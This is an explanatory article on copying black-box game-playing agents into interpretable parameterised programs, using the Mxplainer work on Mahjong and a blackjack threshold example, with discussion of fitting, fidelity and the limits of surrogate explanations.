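# Distilling a black-box game agent into a readable program with adjustable parameters

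## What it means to copy a black-box player into a readable program

Computer programs play many board and card games at least as well as human professionals. Most of the strong ones are neural networks, which output a move without an explanation, so someone studying a Mahjong network can see which tile it discarded but not why.

One response is to write a second, ordinary program for the same game, with steps a player can follow and some numbers left adjustable. A computer then sets those numbers so that the program's moves match the network's as closely as possible. Each number represents something a player would recognise, such as a preference for one kind of winning hand. A person can then read the numbers, compare them with those for another player, and trace any move through the program.

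The teacher is the network. The template is a hand-written program whose numbers, called parameters, have not yet been set. The copy is the same program with those parameters fitted. In *Mxplainer*, Li, Lu and colleagues at Peking University (2025) copied two Mahjong programs and one human player this way. They also tried the method on blackjack, where the whole copy fits into a small table.

### Positions, policies and teachers

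A position means everything that the player to move can observe. In chess, that is the whole board. In Mahjong, it includes the player's own tiles and the discards on the table, but not the tiles in the other three hands. The technical literature usually calls this a "state", although strictly, a player who sees only part of the state receives an "observation" of it (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

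A policy is a rule for choosing a move (an action, a) in every position (a state, s). A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, written π(s) = a, and a stochastic policy gives each possible action a probability, written π(a|s). "Take a free piece when you can" is only part of a policy, because it gives no move when there is no free piece.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. A large neural network is a black box in the first sense even to people who have all its weights. The difference matters little for copying, because the method needs only positions and the moves the teacher made in them. A human player can therefore be the teacher too.

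Learning a policy from a teacher's moves is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the copy to predict the teacher's move in each recorded position, much as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. A copy that makes a mistake may reach positions that the teacher never reached, where the record has no moves to learn from, and one mistake then leads to others. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) describes two methods, DAgger and VIPER, that address this by querying the teacher for its move in the positions that the copy reaches. These methods need a teacher that is available throughout training. Behaviour cloning needs only a fixed record of old games, which may be all there is for a human opponent on a website.

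### The procedure in four steps

Someone who knows the game first writes a template, deciding which quantities matter, in what order the program computes them, and which numbers remain adjustable. In *Mxplainer*'s Mahjong template, for instance, a search lists the winning hands within reach, and the parameters determine how those hands are weighed against each other. *Mxplainer* points out that only the construction of the template depends on the particular game, and a computer can do the rest. The person who writes the template therefore limits what the copy can express, because fitting can only select a policy from those the template allows.

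The next step is to collect the teacher's moves, either from stored games or by querying the teacher, and usually to set aside some of the games for testing.

In the third step, a computer fits the parameters by searching for the values that make the template best reproduce the teacher's moves. It could try every combination of values for two or three parameters, but with more it needs a method that improves them all together in small steps. *Mxplainer* does this by rewriting part of the program as an equivalent neural network whose weights are the parameters. The fitted values then go back into the readable program unchanged.

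The last steps are to read the copy and test it. A reader can look at all the parameters together to understand the player's general style, or follow the calculation in one position to find the reason for a single move. The test measures fidelity by comparing the copy's moves with the teacher's on games not used in the fitting. Fidelity is separate from how often the copy wins, and a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other.

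### The smallest case: blackjack

In blackjack, the player tries to get as close to 21 as possible without going over. Face cards count as 10, and an ace counts as 1 or 11. *Monte Carlo Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on learning from trial and reward, uses a simplified version in which the player can only hit (take another card) or stick (stop). The dealer must hit below 17 and stick at 17 or above. The cards come from an infinite deck, so keeping track of the cards already dealt gives no advantage. An ace is "usable" if the player can count it as 11 without going over 21.

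A player with a sum below 12 should always hit, since no card can take the sum over 21. The positions that call for a decision therefore differ only in the player's sum (12 to 21), the dealer's one visible card (ace to 10), and whether the player holds a usable ace, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 positions.

*Mxplainer*'s appendix has a template for this game with one threshold for each combination of the dealer's card and whether the player has a usable ace. There are 20 combinations, so the template has 20 parameters. The program looks up the threshold for the current combination, hits if the player's sum is below it, and otherwise sticks.

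Fitting is easy to follow here because each recorded position affects only one threshold. Suppose the teacher, without a usable ace and facing a 10, hits on every sum from 12 to 16 and sticks on 17 or more. Only a threshold of 17 reproduces all those moves. If the record contained only a hit on 14 and a stick on 18, any threshold from 15 to 18 would fit equally well, and the fitted value would depend partly on which positions happened to be recorded.

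As teacher, Li and colleagues took the optimal strategy, and they report that the copy learned exactly the same behaviour. IntroRL's *Chapter 5 Monte Carlo*, the documentation of a software package that works through the textbook's examples, prints the optimal strategy position by position. The lowest sum on which that strategy sticks gives the threshold for each pair:

| Dealer's card | Ace | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
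|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable ace | 17 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Usable ace | 19 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 19 |

A player with a 10 and a 6 against a dealer's 6 holds 16, which is above the threshold of 12, and sticks. Against a dealer's 10, the same hand is below the threshold of 17, and the player hits. A person can also learn general strategy from the table. When the dealer shows a 4, 5 or 6, he has a good chance of going over 21, so the player does well to stick early. The thresholds are higher with a usable ace because the ace can drop from 11 to 1, so the next card cannot take the hand over 21.

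Twenty numbers can describe the optimal strategy in 200 positions because, for each pair, the strategy hits below one sum and sticks from that sum up. Most policies don't follow this pattern. With two moves in each of 200 positions, there are 2^200 deterministic policies, about 10^60. If each threshold can take eleven values (12 to 21, or "never stick"), the template can express 11^20 of them, fewer than 10^21. The perfect match in the appendix shows that the fitting works when the template can express the teacher's policy, but in Mahjong nobody knows beforehand whether it can.

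A fitted number also reflects the teacher's small errors. IntroRL ran the same learning problem with a different weight on later rewards, and the policy it learned hit on 12 against a dealer's 4, where the table above has the player stick. A policy learned with another method stuck on 16 against a 10. Hitting and sticking are presumably almost equal in value in those two hands. A copy of either policy would have a threshold one higher or one lower than the table's, but that difference would not be evidence of a strategic preference.

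### An interpretable copy and an explanation of the teacher

People often merge two claims about such a copy: that a person can follow every step from position to move, and that those steps are the reasons the teacher moved as it did. The blackjack table clearly satisfies the first claim. It may not satisfy the second, because the teacher may have found its policy with the methods in Sutton and Barto's chapter. In those methods, a program plays many simulated games, averages the results of hitting and of sticking in each position, and chooses the move with the higher average. That calculation uses no threshold, so the copy arrives at its moves differently, even though it agrees with the teacher in all 200 positions.

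In *Mxplainer*, Li and colleagues call their filled-in programs "inherently explainable" because experts can understand each calculation in them. In their review of earlier work, they also class imitation learning as a post hoc technique, one that uses an additional model to explain an existing one. Both descriptions are correct as long as "inherently explainable" describes the copy and "post hoc" describes its use in explaining the teacher.

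Saulières reviews more than 250 papers from explainable reinforcement learning, the field that studies such questions, and sorts them by what they explain (a whole policy, a stretch of play, or a single move) and how they do it. In the survey, methods that produce an interpretable policy either learn a readable policy from the start (54 papers) or train a readable surrogate to imitate an opaque policy (34 papers). Decision trees make up about half of the surrogates, and only five papers use programs. The survey stops at papers from 2024, before *Mxplainer*, but copying a teacher into a template belongs with the five that use programs. It is also model-agnostic in the survey's sense, since it uses the teacher's observed behaviour and not its internals. Saulières classes all methods that produce an interpretable policy as explanations of policies, because the readable policy is their main product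 and the reason for a single move can be read from it.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to using surrogates as explanations because a surrogate cannot be completely faithful to what the original computes. If it were, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original any more. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no firm ground for trusting any particular explanation.

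The other part of the argument would hold even if the agreement were nearly perfect, because two models can give the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model to approximate it. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, and Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations. She proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations".

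In an earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues tie the explanatory power of a copy to how closely it approximates the teacher. In the blackjack case, the approximation is perfect, but the thresholds still don't show how the teacher computes. This suggests that closeness, though necessary, is not sufficient to explain the teacher.

Rudin's remedy is to replace the black box with an interpretable model. She argues that this need not reduce accuracy, at least where the data come as meaningful, structured features. For example, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS does. It is doubtful how far this applies to a game like Mahjong. Still, the remedy works very well when the copy itself will play the game, because the copy's steps are then the actual reasons for its moves, and the black box only supplied the examples. Someone still has to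 check that the copy plays well enough, since even a copy that usually chooses the same move as the black box may play badly. Dispoto and colleagues give the example of a trading program. Most of the time it hardly matters whether the program buys, and nearly all the profit depends on a few moments of large price changes. A simple copy could match the expert on quiet days and still get those moments wrong.

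Her paper is mainly about high-stakes decisions and finding faults in models, so it does not rule out every use of a copy in games. People want such copies for three purposes, and how serious the objection is depends on the purpose.

Li and colleagues put learning from a strong player first among their purposes, and the objection has little force here. Students need sound advice they can apply, and the blackjack table gives them that regardless of how the teacher arrived at its policy.

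To compare players, researchers can fit the same template to each one and use the fitted numbers to see where their habits differ. The result is a summary of each player, which is enough to compare their styles.

The greatest doubt concerns using the copy to check and adjust behaviour. A person can change a parameter and watch the copy's play change, as Li and colleagues did with one of their Mahjong copies, but the teacher stays the same. Checking the teacher by reading the copy is riskier still. A blackjack teacher might play the optimal strategy except that it hits on 19 when it has no usable ace and the dealer shows a 5. No threshold can express that fault, so the best available value for the pair is still 12. The copy agrees with the teacher in 199 of 200 positions, and someone who reads its twenty thresholds would find nothing wrong. They would discover the fault only by examining the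 individual disagreements instead of the percentage.

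## Building a template for Mahjong

A Blackjack strategy fits in a table because only 200 positions call for a decision. Mahjong has far too many positions for a table. On average, about 10^48 game states are consistent with what one Mahjong player can see, compared with about 10^3 in two-player Texas hold'em. A Mahjong template therefore has to calculate each move from general ideas about the game. Mxplainer's template uses ideas that players already have. It works out which winning hands are within reach, estimates how promising each one is, and discards the tile that the promising hands need least.

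### The rules that matter here

The teachers in *Mxplainer* play a competition form of Mahjong. *Official International Mahjong* (Lu, Li and Li, 2023) gives the full rules. The game has three suits (dots, bamboos and characters), each numbered from one to nine, and seven kinds of honour tile (four winds and three dragons). There are four copies of each of these 34 kinds, so the set has 136 tiles. A full set also contains eight flower tiles, but the organisers of AI competitions remove them because they affect only the score and add luck.

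Each player starts with 13 tiles that the others cannot see. On each turn, a player draws a tile and discards one face up. The first player to complete a winning hand with a 14th tile ends the game. The usual winning hand has four melds and a pair. A meld is either a chow (three consecutive numbers in one suit), a pung (three identical tiles) or a kong (four identical tiles, which count as three).

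A player can also take a tile that someone else has just discarded. Anyone may claim it to complete a pung, but only the next player in turn may claim it for a chow. The completed meld then lies face up on the table. If the discard completes a winning hand, any player may claim it.

A winning hand usually consists of four melds and a pair, and it must also score at least 8 points. The rules list 81 scoring patterns, called fans, each worth between 1 and 88 points. For example, a hand of four pungs earns 6 points for that pattern, and if one of the pungs consists of dragons, it adds the 2 points needed to win. Some fans, such as Seven Pairs, replace the usual shape of the hand.

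Most of the skill in Mahjong lies in choosing which hand to aim for. According to Li and colleagues, players usually pick out several high-value fans close to the tiles they were dealt, then settle on one as they get new tiles. Two good players with the same tiles can aim for different hands, and the template's parameters are meant to record such differences.

### Earlier hand-written players

Before *Mxplainer*, people had written Mahjong programs by hand, including most teams in the first AI competition for these rules, in 2020. The simplest programs search for the fewest tiles they must replace to reach a winning shape, keep the useful tiles and discard one of the rest. But the nearest winning shape may be worth fewer than the required 8 points. Adding the scoring conditions to the search makes it too large to finish in the time allowed.

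Other programs choose a pattern first. For instance, a program holding five pairs may aim for Seven Pairs from then on and follow detailed instructions for that pattern. Some consider dozens of patterns, each with its own entry condition. These programs' strength depends on how well their writers play, and in both competitions they generally did worse than programs that had learned from data.

Mxplainer's template is also hand-written, but it considers many possible hands at once instead of choosing one pattern by a fixed rule. Hand-written programs have been the weaker players, so a copy built this way may not play as well as a neural-network teacher.

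### Listing the hands within reach

The program has a search component, which lists possible winning hands, and a calculation component, which uses the list to choose a move. All the adjustable parameters are in the calculation component, so the search is the same for every teacher.

The search builds the list using dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining stored solutions to smaller ones. It generates combinations of tiles and tests whether each would count as a win under the rules, including the 8-point minimum. For each winning hand, it records the missing tiles (those the player still needs), the redundant tiles (those the player holds but the winning hand doesn't use), and the fans the hand would score. A player holding 14 tiles has as many redundant tiles as missing ones, because the winning hand also has 14.

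Each missing tile also has two yes-or-no marks, one for a pung and one for a chow, which record whether the player already holds the other two tiles of that set. The calculation uses these marks to determine whether the player could claim the tile from someone else's discard.

The search returns at most 64 hands, those with the fewest missing tiles first. Many of them score the same fans and differ only in a tile or two, because the program treats each different set of missing tiles as a separate hand. For each kind of tile, the program also passes along the number of copies the player cannot see, whether they are in the wall (the stack from which players draw) or in another player's hand.

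### The value of a hand

The calculation component gives each listed hand a value. For a hand with k missing tiles and n fans, the formula is:

V = 100 × (d₁ + c₁) × (d₂ + c₂) × … × (dₖ + cₖ) × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

For each missing tile, d is the estimated chance of drawing it and c is the estimated chance of claiming it from a discard. The formula adds the two because either way of getting the tile is enough, and multiplies across tiles because the player needs all of them. Each w is the weight of one fan in the hand. The factor of 100 is the same for every hand, so it doesn't affect the choice.

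Both chances start from the share of unseen tiles that are of the right kind. If u copies of the tile are unseen and N tiles are unseen altogether, that share is u/N. In the journal version of *Mxplainer*, the two chances are:

d = a × u/N

c = s × u/N

Here s is the number of opponents from whom the player could claim the tile. It is 3 if the tile would complete a pung, 1 if it would complete a chow, and 0 otherwise. The factor a adjusts the chance of drawing the tile. It is a weighted sum of facts about the position, and its weights are among the parameters.

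Suppose that a equals 1, nobody has discarded yet, and the player holds 14 tiles, which leaves 122 unseen. A tile with four unseen copies that completes neither a pung nor a chow has a chance of 4/122, or 3.3%. A 7 of bamboos that would fit between a 6 and an 8 also has four unseen copies, but the player could claim it from one opponent, so its chance doubles to 6.6%. The third tile of a pung has only two unseen copies, but the player could claim it from any of three opponents, so its chance is 4 × 2/122, which is also 6.6%.

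In the first version, which Li and colleagues posted in June 2025, the factor a applied to claims instead of draws, so d was u/N and c was a × s × u/N. They later compared several arrangements and kept the one with the adjustable draw because it matched the teacher best without many more parameters. They also give a reason for treating the two chances differently. The wall is passive, so a count of unseen tiles describes it reasonably well, whereas opponents choose their discards and may hold back a tile that someone needs. The formula ignores these choices and treats a discard as a random unseen tile.

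V is called an estimated "win rate" in the first version and a "value" in the journal version. The newer name is better because V is not a probability, since it includes the fan weights and counts only one chance at each tile. A player near the start of a game has about twenty draws to come, and the chance that at least one of them is one of four unseen copies is about one half, far more than 3.3%. The formula therefore exaggerates how much each further missing tile reduces a hand's prospects. Fitting can correct part of this in the journal version, because the formula allows a to exceed 1, and a larger a raises every chance of a draw.

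### From values to a move

To choose a discard, the program gives each tile t in the player's hand a score:

Score(t) = b(t) × (the sum of V over all listed hands in which t is redundant)

It then discards the tile with the highest score. Here b(t) is a weight for that kind of tile. A tile scores highly if the most valuable hands don't need it, and one very good hand can outweigh a large number of nearly worthless ones.

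When another player discards a tile that would complete a chow or a pung, the program calculates the values that would result if it claims the tile and if it passes, then chooses the option with the highest value. The five options are pass, pung, and three kinds of chow, depending on whether the claimed tile is the lowest, middle or highest of the run. These options and the 34 possible discards make up the program's 39 outputs.

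The program has no separate output for a kong. If the player holds three identical tiles, draws the fourth and is about to discard it, the program declares a kong instead. Two similar rules cover the other ways of making one. Li and colleagues justify these rules by arguing that a kong in these cases always adds value without changing the plan.

### The 126 parameters

The formulas contain three groups of parameters.

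| Group | Number | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fan weights | 80 | The value of every hand that includes the fan |
| Availability weights | 12 | The factor a, which adjusts the chance of drawing a tile (of claiming it, in the first version) |
| Tile weights | 34 | The discard score of each kind of tile |

The template has a weight for each scoring pattern, or fan, except one, presumably the bonus for flower tiles. Li and colleagues intended these weights to settle the choice between hands that are equally far away. They assume that some fans are harder to complete than others and that players have their own preferences. Difficulty and preference are hard to separate in a record of moves, so each weight represents their product. A player's weight can therefore be larger for one fan than for another without the player preferring that fan. The weights are meant for comparing different players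 on the same fan.

The availability weights are the least readable group. They multiply the following twelve quantities, where N is again the total number of unseen tiles and L is the length of the game so far:

- N, 1/N and 1 − 1/N
- L, 1/L and 1 − 1/L
- the number of unseen copies of the tile itself and of the two tiles on either side of it in its suit (five counts)
- a constant

Two of these quantities are redundant. Since 1/N and 1 − 1/N always add up to 1, the same value as the constant, adding an amount to both of their weights and subtracting it from the constant's weight leaves every move unchanged. The same is true of 1/L and 1 − 1/L. The factor a therefore has only ten independent weights, and someone who interprets the twelve separately could mistake an accident of the fitting for a feature of the player.

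The tile weights are meant to break ties between equally useless tiles, but the formula multiplies every tile's score by its weight, whether or not there is a tie. A tile whose weight is 10% higher than another's will be discarded first even when the other tile's sum is 9% higher. Similarly, large enough fan weights can rank a distant hand above a nearer one.

Li and colleagues chose so few parameters to keep the program readable. Each threshold in the blackjack table governs at most ten positions, and changing it doesn't affect the rest of the table. But the Seven Pairs weight in the Mahjong template matters wherever the search lists a Seven Pairs hand, so it can affect decisions in an enormous number of positions.

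### One discard worked through

Li and colleagues trace one decision in the first version of the paper. The teacher is the strongest program for these rules on Botzone, an online platform where AI programs play each other. The teacher makes the first discard of the game, the 9 of bamboos. The copy, with its parameters fitted to this teacher, lists 64 possible hands. The paper prints four of them, each with a different main fan. In the table below, B stands for bamboos, C for characters and D for dots, and the honour tiles are the north wind (NW), the red dragon (RD) and the white dragon (WD).

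| Main fan | Points | Value | Redundant tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser Honors and Knitted Tiles | 12 | 1.000 | D7, C9, B6, B8, B9 |
| Knitted Straight | 12 | 0.125 | C9, B9, NW, RD, WD |
| Pure Straight | 16 | 0.018 | D2, C3, C6, NW, RD, WD |
| Seven Pairs | 24 | 0.017 | B6, B8, B9, NW, RD, WD |

Lesser Honors and Knitted Tiles is an unusual hand with no melds, made of 14 different tiles from a set of 16: the 1, 4 and 7 of one suit, the 2, 5 and 8 of another, the 3, 6 and 9 of the third, and the seven honors. Knitted Straight needs all nine of those suited tiles plus a meld and a pair. Pure Straight needs the 1 to 9 of a single suit, as three chows, plus another meld and a pair.

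The values are in nearly the reverse order of the points. Seven Pairs would score twice as much as either knitted hand, but it has the lowest value of the four. The formula does not include the official points. They matter only for the 8-point minimum and for any influence they had on the teacher's moves, which the fan weights may reflect.

Multiplying five chances of a few percent each would give a tiny number, so the printed values are presumably scaled to make the best hand equal 1. The two knitted hands each lack five tiles. Most missing tiles have similar chances this early in the game, so the eightfold gap between the two hands probably comes mainly from the fan weights. Pure Straight and Seven Pairs each lack six tiles, and their values are less than one-fiftieth of the best hand's.

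The next step is to add up, for each tile, the values of the hands in which it is redundant. For the 9 of bamboos, these are all the hands in the table except Pure Straight:

1.000 + 0.125 + 0.017 = 1.142

The 9 of characters is redundant only in the two knitted hands:

1.000 + 0.125 = 1.125

The same addition for the other tiles gives these totals, before the program applies the tile weights:

| Tile | Sum over the four hands |
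|---|---|
| B9 | 1.142 |
| C9 | 1.125 |
| B6, B8 | 1.017 |
| D7 | 1.000 |
| NW, RD, WD | 0.160 |
| D2, C3, C6 | 0.018 |

The 9 of bamboos scores highest, which matches the teacher's discard. The table also shows why the player keeps three isolated honour tiles, which a beginner might discard first. Three of the four hands do not use them, but the best hand does, and its value is greater than that of the other three combined.

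The 9 of characters is redundant, even though the hand calls for the 3, 6 and 9 of characters, because the player holds two copies of it and a hand of 14 different tiles has room for only one. Comparing the lists of redundant tiles shows that this is the player's only pair.

These sums show how the calculation works, but they cover only four of the 64 hands that the program adds up, which is not enough to reproduce its result. In the table, the 9 of bamboos leads so narrowly that a tile weight only 2% larger for the 9 of characters would reverse the order. Li and colleagues report that the 9 of bamboos leads by a large margin in the full calculation, so most of that margin must come from the 60 hands they do not print or from the tile weights.

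Some of those sixty hands probably differ from the best one by only one or two tiles. The player holds nine of the 16 tiles that Lesser Honors and Knitted Tiles can use and needs any five of the other seven. The program defines a hand by its exact tiles, so the 21 ways to choose those five count as 21 separate hands. When it adds up the values, a plan that can succeed in many ways counts many times, as it should. The value of a single hand doesn't include the other ways to complete the plan.

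### Why the list stops at 64

There are billions of possible winning hands, so the program must limit which ones it considers. Li and colleagues argue that usually only the hands missing the fewest tiles matter, because the chance of completing a hand falls by a factor of roughly 34 with each additional missing tile. A hand missing one more tile would need fan weights about 34 times as large to matter equally.

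To check the cut-off, Li and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 game logs of the Botzone teacher. In each position, they looked for the hands with the fewest missing tiles and measured goal recall, the share of these nearest hands that a list of a given length contains. A position had 13.28 nearest hands on average. A limit of 64 is nearly five times that and usually leaves room for more distant hands.

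An average can hide large differences between positions. In the example above, a search that finds every combination returns 21 nearest hands of one kind alone, so a limit of 16 would leave some out. The authors therefore also fitted copies with limits of 16, 32, 64 and 128 and compared their moves with the teacher's. Agreement improved substantially between 16 and 64 but only slightly between 64 and 128.

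This is good evidence that 64 is enough for that teacher, but weaker evidence that it is enough for a player with different habits. The recall study counts only the nearest hands, so it would not reveal a problem with a player who patiently pursues a rare, high-scoring hand from far away. If nearer hands fill all 64 places, the program never calculates a value for the distant hand, and even a huge fan weight cannot make the program consider it.

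### What fitting cannot change

The limit of 64 and the rule for kongs are the same for every teacher. A teacher that prefers to keep four identical tiles as two of its seven pairs, which the game allows, may therefore choose a different move from the copy, whatever the weights are.

Other decisions are less visible because they are built into the form of the equations. The program scores a discard only by its effect on the player's own winning hands, so it cannot keep a tile just because an opponent might need it. The formula for claims is also simplified. A player can take the final tile of a winning hand from any opponent, but the published formula allows only one source for a chow, even when the chow would complete the hand.

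The template's designers can revise such choices, but doing so means changing the template itself. They did this when they moved the adjustable factor from claims to draws, after comparing several designs.

The fan weights are also constant throughout the game, and the formula adds them. A sum cannot show that a player values two fans separately but sees little benefit in combining them. A player may also be keen on Seven Pairs in the first few turns and lose interest once half the wall has gone. The program can lower the value of a Seven Pairs hand late in the game if the missing tiles have become hard to get, but it cannot change the weight on the fan itself.

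## Fitting the parameters to the teacher's moves

Li and colleagues set the Mahjong template's 126 parameters by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. The computer starts from arbitrary values and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how badly the template's choices match the teacher's moves. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each parameter increased. Finally, it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

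Most of the template's formulas consist of additions and multiplications, whose slopes are easy to calculate. But the program also has branches, which follow different instructions in different positions, and loops, which repeat an instruction as often as the position requires. PyTorch, the software that Li and colleagues use, can find slopes through ordinary branches and loops, but only one position at a time. To process many positions together, it has to do the same arithmetic for all of them. So Li and colleagues rewrite the calculation component as a network that carries out the same operations in every position and varies only in its input numbers.

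### A branch and a loop in both forms

One branch in the template sets s, the number of opponents from whom the player could claim a missing tile. In the ordinary program, it looks like this:

```
if the tile would complete a pung:        s = 3
otherwise, if it would complete a chow:   s = 1
otherwise:                                s = 0
```

The network replaces the branch with a one-hot mask, a row of numbers with a 1 for the case that applies and a 0 for each of the others:

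```
s = 3 × m₁ + 1 × m₂ + 0 × m₃
```

For a tile that would complete a chow, the mask is (0, 1, 0), and s is 1. The cases here are constants, but they can also be whole calculations. If they are, the network does every calculation and multiplies the unwanted results by zero.

The loop that calculates the value of a hand multiplies together the chances of getting its missing tiles:

```
v = 100
for each missing tile i:
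    v = v × (dᵢ + cᵢ)
```

Some hands lack two tiles and others six, so the number of repetitions varies. The network always multiplies the same number of factors, 34 in the published code, and fills the unused places with padding. An indicator r is 1 for a real tile and 0 for padding:

```
v = 100 × [r₁ × (d₁ + c₁) + 1 − r₁] × … × [r₃₄ × (d₃₄ + c₃₄) + 1 − r₃₄]
```

A real tile contributes its chance, and padding contributes 1, which leaves the product unchanged. For a hand that lacks two tiles with chances of 6.6% and 3.3%, both forms give 100 × 0.066 × 0.033, or about 0.22. Padding with 0 would give every hand a value of 0. In a sum, however, the padding must be 0. When the program adds up hands to score a discard and the search has found only 50 of them, the other 14 places add nothing.

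In the journal version of their paper, Li and colleagues prove that the program and the network give the same output for every input if three conditions hold:

- Every loop in the program has the same upper limit as in the network, with padding in the unused places.
- Every branch condition determines exactly one mask.
- The operation that combines a loop's results gives the same answer in any order and grouping, and the padding value leaves that answer unchanged.

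The proof is that a one-hot mask adds zeros to the result of the branch that applies, and the padding doesn't change sums or products.

In practice, every branch must also give a finite number, even where it does not apply. In an example from the paper's appendix, one of three branches divides a by b. If b is 0 and another branch applies, the ordinary program never does the division. The network does it anyway and multiplies the resulting infinity by zero, which gives an error value in computer arithmetic. This cannot happen in the Mahjong branch above, because its results are constants, but anyone who converts another program has to check for it.

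Li and colleagues also tested the conversion on 10,000 positions sampled from their database. They gave the network random parameters and copied these into the program. The hand values and tile scores were identical in every position. This is good evidence that the fitted parameters mean the same thing in the program as in the network. It doesn't show that the program matches the teacher, because the program and network would agree equally well if the template were a poor model of the teacher.

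### What gradient descent cannot adjust

The search for winning hands stays outside the network. It has no parameters, so its list for a given position doesn't change during training, and the computer can run the search once per position and store the list as input data. Gradient descent would not help with the search anyway, because there is no slope to follow. A combination of tiles either wins or doesn't, and raising the limit from 64 to 65 hands either adds a hand or changes nothing.

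The masks in the Mahjong template also depend only on the position, so the computer can prepare them in advance. A branch that depends on a parameter is harder to train. In the blackjack template, the program hits when the player's sum is below a threshold. The network calculates the mask for this branch as it runs, which the rules in the appendix allow. If the threshold rises from 15.2 to 15.3, every hand gets the same mask as before, because the player's sum is a whole number. The loss doesn't change, so the slope is zero and gradient descent leaves the threshold where it is, even if 17 would match the teacher much better. At 16, the mask jumps from one branch to the other, and the slope is undefined.

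The equivalence proof still applies in this case, since it covers the outputs and not the slopes. A program can therefore be convertible and still not trainable. A common remedy is to replace the jump with a smooth curve, such as this one for a threshold θ:

chance of hitting = 1 / (1 + e^(sum − θ))

With a sum of 14, the chance is 76.9% for a threshold of 15.2 and 78.6% for 15.3, so a small change in the threshold now has a small effect. Blackjack doesn't need this remedy because each threshold can be fitted separately, and trying eleven values for each of the twenty thresholds takes only 220 checks. When parameters affect each other and the program has no useful slopes, researchers use methods such as the genetic algorithms and simulations used for chess and four-in-a-row. Changing the program's structure requires searching over programs.

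The Mahjong program has a similar jump at the end, where it picks the tile with the highest score. Slightly increasing a tile weight usually doesn't change which tile it picks, so training uses the scores instead of the final choice.

### The loss

Li and colleagues use cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing among options. The first step is to turn the scores into probabilities, usually by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For three tiles with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the teacher's move. It is 0.41 if the teacher discarded the first tile, 1.41 for the second and 2.41 for the third. Training lowers the average loss over all the positions in the record.

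The slope of this loss for each score is the probability of that move, minus 1 if it is the teacher's move. If the teacher discarded the second tile, the slopes are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. The next step therefore raises the second tile's score and lowers the other two, the first more than the third. The computer traces these changes back through the formulas to the parameters. For example, a tile's score is its weight times the sum of certain hand values, so its weight changes most in positions where that sum is large.

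The raw hand values are so small that scores based on them would give every tile almost the same probability. Training presumably uses rescaled scores, like the hand values in the worked discard.

Cross-entropy can also use a teacher's own probabilities, if they are available. These would show when the teacher has no preference between two useless tiles. Botzone's logs contain only the moves, so Li and colleagues treat the recorded move as the one correct answer for all three teachers. If the teacher picks between two tiles at random, even a copy with a perfect template can do no better than give each a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 rather than zero.

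Li and colleagues add a penalty for each fan weight θ:

penalty = (θ − |θ|)²

For a positive weight, θ − |θ| is 0, so the penalty is 0. For a negative weight, θ − |θ| equals 2θ, so the penalty is 4θ². A weight of −0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a weight of −0.1 gives a penalty of 0.04. Without the penalty, fitting could give some hands negative values. Since a tile's score is a sum over the hands that don't need it, a negative value would make the program keep tiles that are useless for that hand.

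The penalty discourages negative weights but doesn't forbid them, so a slightly negative weight can remain if it improves the match enough. Li and colleagues call the penalty "L2-regularization", which usually means a penalty on large weights of either sign, but this one doesn't apply to positive weights. It also doesn't apply to the availability weights, although a negative factor a would mean a negative chance of drawing a tile.

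### The recorded games

The three Mahjong teachers are very different players, and their records come from different sources.

| Teacher | Games | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A simple program that aims only for Seven Pairs | About 8,000 | Play against itself |
| The strongest program on Botzone | About 50,000 | Play against itself |
| A human on the website MahjongSoft | About 34,000 | Public records from more than three years |

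Li and colleagues wrote the Seven Pairs program as a test case, with a fixed order for discarding equally useless tiles. Because they know the program's preferences in advance, they can check whether the fitting recovers them.

They divided each record into games for training, validation and testing, with no game in more than one group. Successive positions in a game share most of their tiles, so testing a copy on positions from its own training games would give it an unfair advantage. For each teacher, they ran the training three times and kept the parameters with the highest accuracy on the validation games. Different runs can end with different parameters because the template multiplies its parameters together, and the loss may have several low points.

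Tens of thousands of games are plenty for fitting most of the 126 parameters, but perhaps not all. A fan weight affects the loss only in positions where the search lists a hand with that fan, and some fans are very rare. People also change over three years, so a single set of parameters fitted to the human record can only describe an average of how this person played.

### How small errors add up

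A copy fitted only to recorded games can drift into positions the teacher never reached, where one mistake leads to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010) show in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the game's length.

The reasoning is simple. Suppose that a game has T moves, that each bad move costs at most 1 point, and that the copy disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the positions the teacher reaches. Until its first mistake, the copy is in positions that the teacher would also have reached. The chance that it makes any mistake during the game is therefore at most T × ε. In the worst case, everything goes wrong from then on, which costs at most T points. Multiplying the two gives the bound:

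extra cost ≤ T²ε

With 20 moves and an error rate of 1%, the copy has at most a 20% chance of losing up to 20 points, so its expected extra loss is at most 4 points. If mistakes didn't lead to other mistakes, the bound would be 0.2 points. In a 40-move game, these bounds rise to 16 and 0.4 points. In a 100-move game, the first bound is 100 points, which is useless because the copy can't lose more than that.

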